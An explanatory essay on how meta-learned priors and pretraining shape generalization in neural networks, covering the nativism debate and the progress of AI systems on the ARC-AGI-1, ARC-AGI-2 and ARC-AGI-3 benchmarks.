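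As a control, McCoy and Griffiths removed one operation at a time from the prior. Networks that had practised without recursion did much worse on formal languages that require it. On languages that require both recursion and synchrony, removing either substantially reduced performance. In English, removing recursion made the network worse at recursive sentences on average, but so did removing synchrony. McCoy and Griffiths had also expected that practice with synchrony would make a network predict that sentences would repeat, as parents' sentences often do, but networks that had practised without it predicted repetition just as strongly. They conclude that the method reliably gives a network the chosen bias within the range of languages it practised on, and that the effects are less predictable outside that range.

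An earlier experiment used a prior with much more specific content. In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) built 20,000 artificial languages that differ in how they divide words into syllables. Every language had the same four preferences: syllables should begin with a consonant, syllables should not end with a consonant, speakers should not add sounds, and speakers should not drop sounds. The languages ranked these preferences differently, so the word "kep" stays the same in one language, loses its final consonant to become "ke" in another, and gains a vowel to become "ke-pa" in a third.

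After 100 examples of a new language, the network with meta-learned weights got 98.8% of new words exactly right, compared with 6.5% for a network with random weights. It also did well on words made entirely of sounds missing from those examples, because each sound had been either a consonant in all the practice languages or a vowel in all of them. When the researchers reversed one or both of the preferences about consonants, the meta-learned network needed 5.6 times as many examples on average, compared with only 1.2 times as many for a network with random weights.

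The network did worse on words longer than any in its practice languages, which had at most five sounds. When the examples from a new language had at most four sounds, it still did well on five-sound words. When the examples had up to five, it got only 59% of six-sound words right.

### A prior or a head start

Critics dispute whether the starting weights in the 2025 experiment contain the prior that the researchers chose, which favoured simple languages. Goodale and colleagues used a pool of 5,000 languages to meta-train some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on more complex ones. The two groups of networks later learned new languages about equally well.

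Goodale and colleagues also meta-trained networks on a single language, such as the one made up of ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC and so on, with its symbols reassigned at random in every episode. Practice on one suitable language could help as much as practice on all 5,000. This suggests that meta-learning did not simply copy the distribution of practice languages into the network, because the network would then have expected every new language to be the one it had practised, and done badly on the rest. Practice on a language that requires no counting, such as one that only repeats a symbol, helped little. Goodale and colleagues infer that the networks learned mechanisms, in particular a counter, which later training could reuse. Another type of network, which cannot learn such counters, gained nothing from the same practice, and this supports their inference. The evidence is indirect, however,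 because they did not look for a counter inside the networks. A reusable counter could also explain McCoy and Griffiths's control, because a network that never practised recursion would have been less likely to develop one.

Well and colleagues argue that starting weights are not a prior in the Bayesian sense. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, but in McCoy and Griffiths's method, nothing keeps the network near its starting weights once it begins training on a new language. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 passes for sets of 10 strings and 15 passes for sets of 100. When Well and colleagues continued past 50 passes, the error on training strings kept falling while the error on new strings rose.

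They also tested how far the network could count. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, it has to end each string after as many Bs as there were As. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, it ended strings with up to 38 As correctly but ended longer ones too early. The Bayesian program had found the rule, so it would be right at any length.

After training on only ten strings, none with more than four As, the same network was correct on strings with up to 51 As. Ten short strings could hardly have taught it to count that far, so most of this ability must have come from the starting weights. The network generalized well beyond its examples of the new language, but Well and colleagues are right that it did not have the general rule. Their objection to the word "prior" matters less here, because starting weights that change how a network generalizes are a prior in the broad sense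 of an expectation that precedes the data, even if further training can gradually remove it.

### The parallel with evolution

For a network about to learn its 25,001st language, these weights are innate because they are present before the first string and determine how the network interprets it. But the outer loop learned them from examples of other languages. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* treats them as the counterpart of "universal factors that are shared across all languages" (2023). Whether they belong with the innate terms or with experience in Marcus's formula depends on whether one counts from the start of the new language or from the start of meta-training.

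Evolution is similar to meta-learning, with an individual's life as the inner loop and natural selection as an outer loop that changes what the next generation starts with. What an individual learns is not passed on in its genes, just as MAML discards each trained copy. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that people acquired their expectations about language in this way. They use meta-learning only to build a learner with chosen expectations.

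The human genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while a brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. MAML does set every starting weight separately, including about 17 million in the recurrent layers of McCoy and Griffiths's network. But a small genome does not rule out innate expectations about language. McCoy and Griffiths point out in the preprint that a single 21-kilobyte program generated all their practice data. A rich set of expectations can have a short description, though some process must still turn that description into a working brain.

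Natural selection is also a much weaker optimizer than MAML. MAML calculates how a small change in each starting weight would have affected the result of learning. Selection acts only on differences in how many offspring individuals leave, and those depend on much besides language. If modern humans have existed for 300,000 years and a generation takes 25 years, they have had about 12,000 generations, less than half the number of languages in the outer loop. This doesn't prove that selection had too little time, because it works on many individuals at once and could reuse older abilities.

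Researchers also chose the network's training languages. When they sampled from Yang and Piantadosi's own prior, 94.4% of the languages contained only one string, so they designed a different set of operations that produced more useful training languages. The experiment therefore shows that a network can encode such a prior and benefit from it, but not whether an outer loop without a designer would produce one. The training of large language models gives some evidence on that question.

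### Pretraining as unplanned meta-learning

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. Suppose a prompt labels several favourable film reviews with the invented word "dax" and others with "wug". A language model can often label the next review correctly, although neither word had this meaning in its training. Ordinary pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of texts, acts as the outer loop, and the inner loop takes place while the model processes a single prompt.

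In-context learning can emerge without anyone dividing the training text into tasks. Chan (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that it emerges when items come in bursts and when there are many rare kinds of item. It is stronger when an item's meaning changes from one context to another. Names in novels have these properties. A minor character's name may occur thirty times in one chapter and nowhere else, and the same name belongs to someone different in another book, so looking back through the chapter helps a model much more than storing facts about the name in its weights. Models used both stored knowledge and context when a few items were very common and most were rare, as words are in ordinary language.

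Data with these features produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, so experience alone was not enough. In McCoy and Griffiths's experiments, however, a recurrent network benefited more from meta-learning than a transformer did. Which design learns better priors seems to depend on whether the network must find items in its input or keep a running count.

#### How many tasks are enough

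*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measures how varied a transformer's training must be before it can solve tasks it wasn't trained on. In each task, a hidden list of eight numbers determines how an input x produces an output y, with some random noise. The transformer sees up to 16 pairs of x and y and has to predict each y from the pairs before it. The researchers draw a fixed collection of hidden lists from a bell-shaped distribution for training, then draw new lists from the same distribution for the test.

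Two strategies are possible. The network can assume that the hidden list is one of those from training and work out which fits best. Or it can allow for any list and estimate it from the examples, which statisticians call ridge regression. If the list has a single number w, so that y is w times x plus noise, the ridge estimate is

w ≈ (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (x₁² + x₂² + … + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in these experiments. Suppose training contained only w = 1 and w = 2, and in the new task w is 3. After five examples with x = 1 and y = 3, the ridge estimate is 15/5.25 = 2.86, and it gets closer to 3 with every further example. A network that considers only the values from training will stay at 2 however many examples it sees.

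With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if those were the only possible tasks, and it did badly on new ones. As the number rose, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Longer training on the same tasks made the transformer rely more on those tasks if their number was below the threshold, but above it, the transformer came closer to ridge regression and solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

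The transformer learned ridge regression, a more general method, even though it does slightly worse on the training tasks than considering only those tasks. The training data alone cannot explain this, so some inductive bias in the network or the training procedure must have favoured the general method. Weight decay, which helped the clock-arithmetic network to stop memorizing, lowered the threshold, and making the network larger raised it.

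This supports the general-capacities view, within limits. All the new tasks belonged to the same family as the training tasks, and with thousands of training tasks in eight dimensions, most new ones probably lay between known ones. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested tasks outside the training family. They trained a transformer on a mixture of straight lines and waves. Given a few points from a new line or wave, the model identified which kind it was and continued it well. They then gave the model points from a line and a wave added together. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two made up most of the sum, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and did not follow from the points.

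The transformer did little better with waves of unusual frequency. Training frequencies averaged 1 and were almost never above 5 or below 0.01. The transformer's predictions were good for moderately rare frequencies but much worse for extreme ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how much the training mixture covers than on a general ability to generalize. The failure with sums resembles that of the networks that had seen gravity and drag only separately and could not predict their combined effect.

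Training on varied tasks can still help a network learn tasks outside the support of its training data. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes families of tasks as flat slices through a larger task space. It proves that diverse training allows in-context learning of tasks in regions where the training distribution has zero probability, and finds the same in GPT-2-style transformers. Diversity also sped up training, because the network first learned what the tasks had in common and then learned their differences much more quickly. Together, these experiments suggest that a network can learn new tasks that share the structure of its training tasks, but gains little ability with tasks that have a different structure.

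#### Priors from ordinary text

Pretraining on text also gives a model expectations about particular subjects, and these can help a different model learn. In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) had a language model continue sentences such as "The impact of smoking on cancer recurrence is" and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". The score is the log of their ratio, so probabilities of 80% and 20% give log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The average score over several wordings became the expected weight of smoking in a simple statistical model, and the spread of the scores became the uncertainty in that weight. The statistical model then combined this Bayesian prior with its data.

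The researchers tested this on 15 data tables, mostly medical or financial, removing certain groups before training. The priors improved predictions for the full population on 13 of the 15, and on average recovered 42% of the performance lost by removing the groups. Fourteen of the tables are public, so the language model may have read about them, but the other consists of private hospital records.

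The priors that models acquire about language may differ from a child's. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, review experiments with artificial languages that break the patterns of human ones, for instance by reversing part of each sentence. Language models often learned these about as easily as real languages. The languages that were hard for the models were mostly random shuffles of words, which would be hard for almost any learner. Bowers and Mitchell conclude that the models lack innate human biases for language. This is reasonable for those models, but the syllable experiment shows that a network can acquire a preference for some kinds of language if its earlier experience favours them.

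### What remains of the nativism dispute

The dispute between nativists and empiricists remains even though the same weights are innate on one time scale and learned on another. The two sides still make different predictions about a child, such as how much language it needs to hear and which mistakes it will make. Whether the weights count as innate or learned depends on when learning is said to begin, and if evolution counts as learning, everything in the mind is learned. But this stretches "experience" beyond what empiricists meant by it. Locke and Hume asked how an individual's ideas arise from what that individual perceives, which does not include natural selection.

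Everyone can agree that learning from few examples requires suitable expectations, or priors, so the dispute moves to whether evolution, earlier learning or a designer supplied them. For AI systems this is the more useful question, and the evidence mostly favours learned priors. After practice on related languages, the same network needed about a tenth as many strings to learn a new one, and pretraining on text produces in-context learning that nobody designed. For people the question is harder, because nobody can rerun evolution or raise a child without earlier experience. In the preprint, McCoy and Griffiths propose testing it indirectly by giving different networks different candidate biases, training them all on what children hear, and seeing which one learns most like a child.

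A nativist can also reply that the dispute is unchanged. For Margolis and Laurence, the question is whether a mind's unlearned acquisition base includes representations and learning mechanisms for particular domains. How the base came about is a separate question, and a nativist can readily say that evolution produced it. By this standard, one has to examine what the starting weights contain. The syllable network began each new language already treating certain sounds as consonants and others as vowels. If children were born with that knowledge, nativists would be right, even if the process that supplied it were as general as MAML. An empiricist could accept an innate counter, however, because a counter is useful for any kind of sequence.

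The reactions to McCoy and Griffiths's English results support this. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a 2025 comment by Bowers, grants that rapid learning of English from such priors would be an important result. It would suggest that language models can serve as models of how people acquire language if they are given something akin to a Universal Grammar, Chomsky's term for innate knowledge of the form that human languages can take. Bowers denies that the simulations show this, and the small gain in perplexity is consistent with that view. A larger gain would have strengthened the nativist case, even though the network acquired all its priors through training.

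The dispute therefore still seems to stand for human minds, since Margolis and Laurence's question has an answer that no account of the outer loop can replace. The dispute matters less for the reach of AI systems. A network can use its starting expectations whether they came from a programmer, a 21-kilobyte generator or a library of text, and how far it generalizes depends on whether those expectations fit the new problem.

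## Grid puzzles with a new rule each time

McCoy and Griffiths's network learned new languages quickly because it had practised on thousands of related ones. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a test on which such practice should not help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that most tests of AI measure skill at a known task, and that developers can increase this skill without making a system any better at new tasks. They can program in their own knowledge of the task, as the makers of chess programs did, or add training data.

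Chollet gives OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, as an example of skill gained from large amounts of data. After the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

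Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The quantities other than skill depend on the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, relative to the program's length. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program still missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

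Suppose two systems reach the same skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The one that needs experience of 0.2 scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25, while the one that needs 0.6 scores only 0.5/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.63. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for real systems, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

If the simplest rule that fits the training cases also handles the test, the difficulty is zero and solving the test earns no credit. In Chollet's example, the right answer is "no" at −0.75 on a line and "yes" at 0.15. The very short rule "yes above zero" fits both points but fails if the answer at −0.1 is "yes". Copying the answer of the nearest known point would have worked there. Chollet is therefore less confident than Goldblum and colleagues that a preference for simple rules is enough.

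A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet claims no more than that, since he offers his definition of intelligence as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one.

Chollet compared deep networks to a lookup table that gives each new input the answer stored for the most similar known input. More data adds entries to the table but does not extend its reach beyond each stored case. He later applied this idea to language models, arguing that pretraining fills a model with a vast number of small programs. The model can retrieve these programs and interpolate between them, but it cannot assemble a new one for an unfamiliar task in a single pass. He concluded that it will fail on new tasks without test-time adaptation,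 which means search, reasoning or further training on the problem it is solving. This claim is weaker than the interpolation view because it allows a learned system to go beyond its training data once it adapts.

### A small puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule. A puzzle shows about three demonstrations, which are pairs of grids in up to ten colours. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. In this example, which is much easier than most ARC puzzles, each grid is a single row, the numbers stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell:

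- 0 3 3 3 0 5 0 → 0 5 5 5 0 0 0
- 2 0 0 4 4 0 0 → 0 0 0 2 2 0 0
- 0 0 0 9 0 1 1 → 0 0 0 0 0 9 9

The new grid is 8 8 0 6 0 0 0. In every demonstration, the larger object takes the colour of the smaller one, and the smaller one disappears, so the answer is 6 6 0 0 0 0 0. The first two demonstrations also fit the rule that the object in the middle of the row takes the colour of the other one, which would give 0 0 0 8 0 0 0, but the third demonstration does not fit that rule.

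To solve the puzzle, a person must see a run of equal numbers as a single object and compare sizes. ARC's puzzles rely only on concepts of this kind, which cover objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet took them from Spelke's theory of core knowledge. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things, because these would favour whoever had learned more about them. Chollet thought that people are born with the core concepts and recommended that developers hard-code them into AI systems, but he acknowledged that researchers do not know exactly which concepts are innate.

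People can solve the puzzles without practice, but not perfectly. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the often-quoted human scores of 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles come from two people who were probably not typical. In a study of 1,729 people recruited online, the average was 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation puzzles.

### From 0% to 98.5%

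Chollet reported in December 2024 that GPT-3 had scored 0% on ARC in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Four years of larger models and more data had made little difference, as his account of language models predicts. Specialized systems did better in a contest run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Entries run offline on limited hardware and are tested on hidden puzzles. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year.

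In December 2024, Chollet and colleagues tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 100 unpublished puzzles. It scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, put the preview's cost at $4,500 a puzzle, compared with $12 for GPT-5.2 a year later. Chollet's formula does not count this saving as a gain in intelligence, because it measures how much information a system needs, not how much computing.

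The Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and now calls the original ARC-AGI-1. The new puzzles often require several rules in sequence, or a rule that changes with the context. Scores fell to about 0% for language models that answered without reasoning and to single digits for reasoning models. People averaged 60%, and at least two people had solved each puzzle. The team NVARC won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03%.

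In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues compared 82 approaches and found that scores on ARC-AGI-2 were two to three times lower than on ARC-AGI-1, whatever the method. They concluded that all the methods had fundamental difficulty combining rules. The best models have since nearly closed this gap, so the difficulty was not a permanent limit of learned systems. In ARC Prize's table of results for November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. Weaker models still do much worse on the second version. Reflection's Beam 1.0, for example, has 74.0% on the first and 23.5% on the second.

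Ten entries in the table, from three companies, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They may all be failing the same few puzzles, perhaps because those puzzles are ambiguous.

Offline systems caught up soon afterwards. On 4 December 2026, the Foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won the year's ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, a score also given in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the 85% target. The systems ran offline on unpublished puzzles, so they could not have looked up the answers.

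### How the solvers work

A reasoning model writes out possible rules, checks them against the demonstrations and revises them. The organizers, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), describe this chain of reasoning in *ARC Prize 2025* as a program written in ordinary language. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. These models have no hand-written rules for grids. Their developers supplied a general architecture, a huge amount of text and training that rewards correct reasoning.

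A refinement loop makes repeated attempts at a puzzle and uses feedback to improve each one. ARC suits this method because a solver can test any proposed rule on the demonstrations, a check that Lake and Baroni's network did not have. The company Poetiq built such a loop as a harness, which is software around an existing model. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the harness has the model write code for the puzzle, runs the code, and has the model fix any errors. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

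*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar system that runs offline. Several copies of an openly available language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. To fit the model onto four modest graphics processors, Frieder removed parts of it and stored most of the rest at three bits per weight. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

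NVARC's winning system from 2025 adapts to each new puzzle by training a small language model further on that puzzle's demonstrations, which changes the model's weights. This method is called test-time training. Three demonstrations are very little data, so such systems create more by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. This builds in the assumption that most rules still hold after such changes.

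Other researchers train models from random weights, without any text. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, far fewer than a language model. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Its main built-in assumption, that repeated small corrections lead to the answer, is as general as the looping that helped transformers with long sums.

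CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 weights, and trains a new network on each puzzle, using no others. The network is trained to describe all the puzzle's grids in as few bits as possible, and it fills in the missing grid as part of that description. Its design treats colours as interchangeable and handles rotated or mirrored grids the same way as the originals, so it has a good deal of geometry built in before training.

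AlexNot, which contains no neural network, looks for the program that describes the demonstrations most compactly, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It changes candidate programs step by step and keeps the better ones, guided by hand-written routines that recognize patterns based on core knowledge. A person can read every rule it finds. This approach is close to the solver that Chollet proposed in 2019 and belongs to the core-knowledge view.

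| System | What it has before the puzzle | How it adapts to the puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | Large-scale pretraining | Reasons at length | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Large-scale pretraining and a hand-built loop | Writes, runs and repairs code | – | 54% |
| NVARC | A small language model trained on synthetic puzzles | Trains on the demonstrations | – | 24.0% |
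| Tiny Recursive Model | Training on ARC puzzles only | Revises a draft answer | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | Built-in symmetries | Trains on that puzzle alone | 20% | 4% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written core knowledge | Searches for a short program | – | 13.3% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences mean little. CompressARC and AlexNot both choose the most compact description they can find. Chollet had not expected the simplest program that fits the examples to generalize well, and these results suggest that choosing the simplest description is enough to solve some puzzles but not most.

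AlexNot takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle and costs $0.000035. NVARC's system cost about $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much. When Case and Danger combined the two, the score rose to 31.53%, so hand-written knowledge evidently helped solve some puzzles that the trained network missed.

The results support Chollet's claim about test-time adaptation, since every system in the table adapts to the puzzle in some way. However, a reasoning model does this with its weights fixed, using a skill it learned in training. If learned reasoning counts as adaptation, the claim limits only what a network can do in a single pass, not what learned systems can do overall.

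### Practice on synthetic puzzles

Chollet wanted ARC to be a test that nobody could practise for. He had people make the puzzles by hand, because a developer could work out how an automatic generator operated and train a system on its output. Other researchers later built generators. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including one that produces new examples for all 400 of the original training puzzles and one that uses language models to write new puzzles. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%.

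In Chollet's formula, this practice raises skill but also counts as experience, which lowers the intelligence score. The skill still has value, because the hidden puzzles have their own rules and a system that had only memorized its practice puzzles would fail on them. The practice seems to work as it did for McCoy and Griffiths, by giving the network suitable expectations about a family of tasks.

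Companies have not disclosed how much their models practised on ARC puzzles, but the models appear to be familiar with the format. The Foundation gives models the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as in ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues infer that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. They call this a new form of overfitting, in which a model does well on hidden puzzles because they resemble public ones it was trained on. They could not tell how much this raised the scores or whether it was deliberate.

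A model cannot work out a new puzzle's rule from the colour code alone, but one that had grasped the rules in general terms should do equally well whichever number stood for green. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, mention preliminary experiments indicating that models have overfitted to the standard number code in both versions of ARC-AGI.

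Chollet and colleagues also concluded that AI reasoning works only on subjects that a model's training covers well, while human reasoning has no such restriction. The claim about humans is too strong if it means that people don't need relevant knowledge, since Chollet himself argues that people solve ARC puzzles efficiently because they already have the core concepts.

New puzzles are a better check than old ones. Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that generates puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and used it to make 1,600. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, whereas ARC puzzles usually have one test grid. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tried, got 63% of the test grids right. It did best on puzzles about centres, at 83%, and worst on counting, at 33%. No model got all ten grids right in more than 24% of the puzzles.

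If errors were random, a model with 63% accuracy would get ten grids in a row right only about 1% of the time. If it either found the whole rule or missed it, it would get all ten right in 63% of the puzzles. The actual figure is in between, so the models often had a rule that worked for only some grids, or made mistakes applying a good rule. These models are much weaker than GPT-6.2, whose consistency on such puzzles nobody has reported.

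### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get the right answer with a rule that the puzzle's designer did not have in mind. In the small puzzle above, the solver could replace the most frequent number with the least frequent one, and delete the least frequent number from its original positions. This gives the right answer every time in that puzzle without any notion of an object. It would fail on a row such as 4 0 4 0 4 0 2 2, where the most frequent number is not in the largest object.

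Mitchell and colleagues have studied this using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles grouped by concept. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported a large gap between GPT-4 and people. Two years later, Beger and colleagues found that o3 got 77% of the grids right when it received them as numbers, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it matched the intended one.

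In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the numbers that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often.

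The rules the models stated matched their own answers in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so they are reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles. The human figure is less certain because, for about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used unintended rules in all of these cases, the human share would have been 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true difference could be smaller than the reported one.

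People might also have used more rules about numbers if they had seen the grids as numbers. When the models received pictures, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often found the rule but could not apply it, perhaps because it misread the grid. Accuracy therefore understated its grasp of the concepts when it received pictures, whereas it overstated it when the model received numbers. All three models in the study are now old.

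Goodman's account of "green" and "grue" applies here. The demonstrations fit both the intended rule and the unintended one, and people choose the rule about objects because they have used the concept of an object so often. For a model trained on a lot of code and many tables, counts and sorted values may be just as natural. A rule based on these is still an abstraction from the demonstrations, but it will fail in different cases from a person's rule.

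Mondorf and colleagues looked for shared concepts inside the models. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving, removing or recolouring objects, had similar internal representations, even when their rules and layouts were quite different. Puzzles about the same spatial concept, such as "inside and outside", were less clearly grouped. The models had thus formed general concepts that cover many puzzles, though not mainly the ones people had used to organize the test.

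### Whether core knowledge must be built in

Hard-coding core knowledge, as Chollet recommended, turned out to be unnecessary for solving the puzzles. The highest-scoring systems are language models that learned about objects, number and space from data. On ARC, they score far higher than systems with built-in knowledge, although the core-knowledge view predicted that extra data would not let them catch up. AlexNot's score of 13.3% shows that hand-written core knowledge can solve some puzzles very cheaply, but nobody has yet used it to solve most of them.

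The claim that built-in knowledge reduces the need for data has better support. CompressARC solved a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training only on the puzzle in front of it, which it could hardly have done without its built-in symmetries. But networks with less built in can compensate with a modest amount of training. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone. Its design encoded each cell's position in the grid but nothing about objects or counting. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so the network could learn them there. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026.

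Small networks can do badly when the puzzles change. Mondorf and colleagues also trained the Tiny Recursive Model on puzzles from their own generator, and it got only 7% of the test grids right. Qwen3.5-27B did far better without training on these puzzles, as the learned-priors view would predict for a model with much broader prior training.

The comparison with people depends on where their core concepts come from. In 2019, Chollet counted these concepts as innate, so a person who solves an ARC puzzle has used strong priors and only a few demonstrations. In their 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues write that children acquire the concepts very early, typically before the age of four. If children learn them, several years of handling objects count as experience in the formula, and people are less efficient than they first seem. They would still need far less practice with the puzzles. A person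 can solve most ARC puzzles the first time they see the format, while CompressARC, which also has no practice on other puzzles, solves one in five.

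## Games without stated rules or goals

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with solved examples, and the solver knows that the task is to fill in a grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games with no examples or stated goals. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has up to seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. They have to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning.

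*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public game called LS20, in which the player carries a symbol to a target. The symbol has to match the target, and touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once.

According to the Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers kept to core knowledge and avoided words and familiar pictures, as in the grid puzzles. They also left out conventions such as green for "go" and tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

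Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practicing on the public ones should help little.

### The human baseline

About ten members of the public tried each game, once and without instructions, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Altogether, 145 of the 342 recorded plays (42%) reached the end of the game. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people in a small group finished each one.

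The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needed:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human number is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. If it is 10 and an AI system takes 20 actions, the system scores (10/20)² = 25%. With 100 actions the formula would give 1%, but official runs stop at five times the human number, so this run would end after 50 actions and score zero. The ratio is capped at 1.15, which prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for several poor levels. Later levels have more weight. In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 of the total and the last for 6/21.

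Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. This rule follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in using experience. In April the Foundation made the baseline easier by replacing the second-best player with the median one, but scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every frontier model scored below 1% on the hidden games, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%.

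Before the release, the Foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could finish. In a run with OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who failed the level, so a comparison with all the testers would favour Astra even more. However, the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester.

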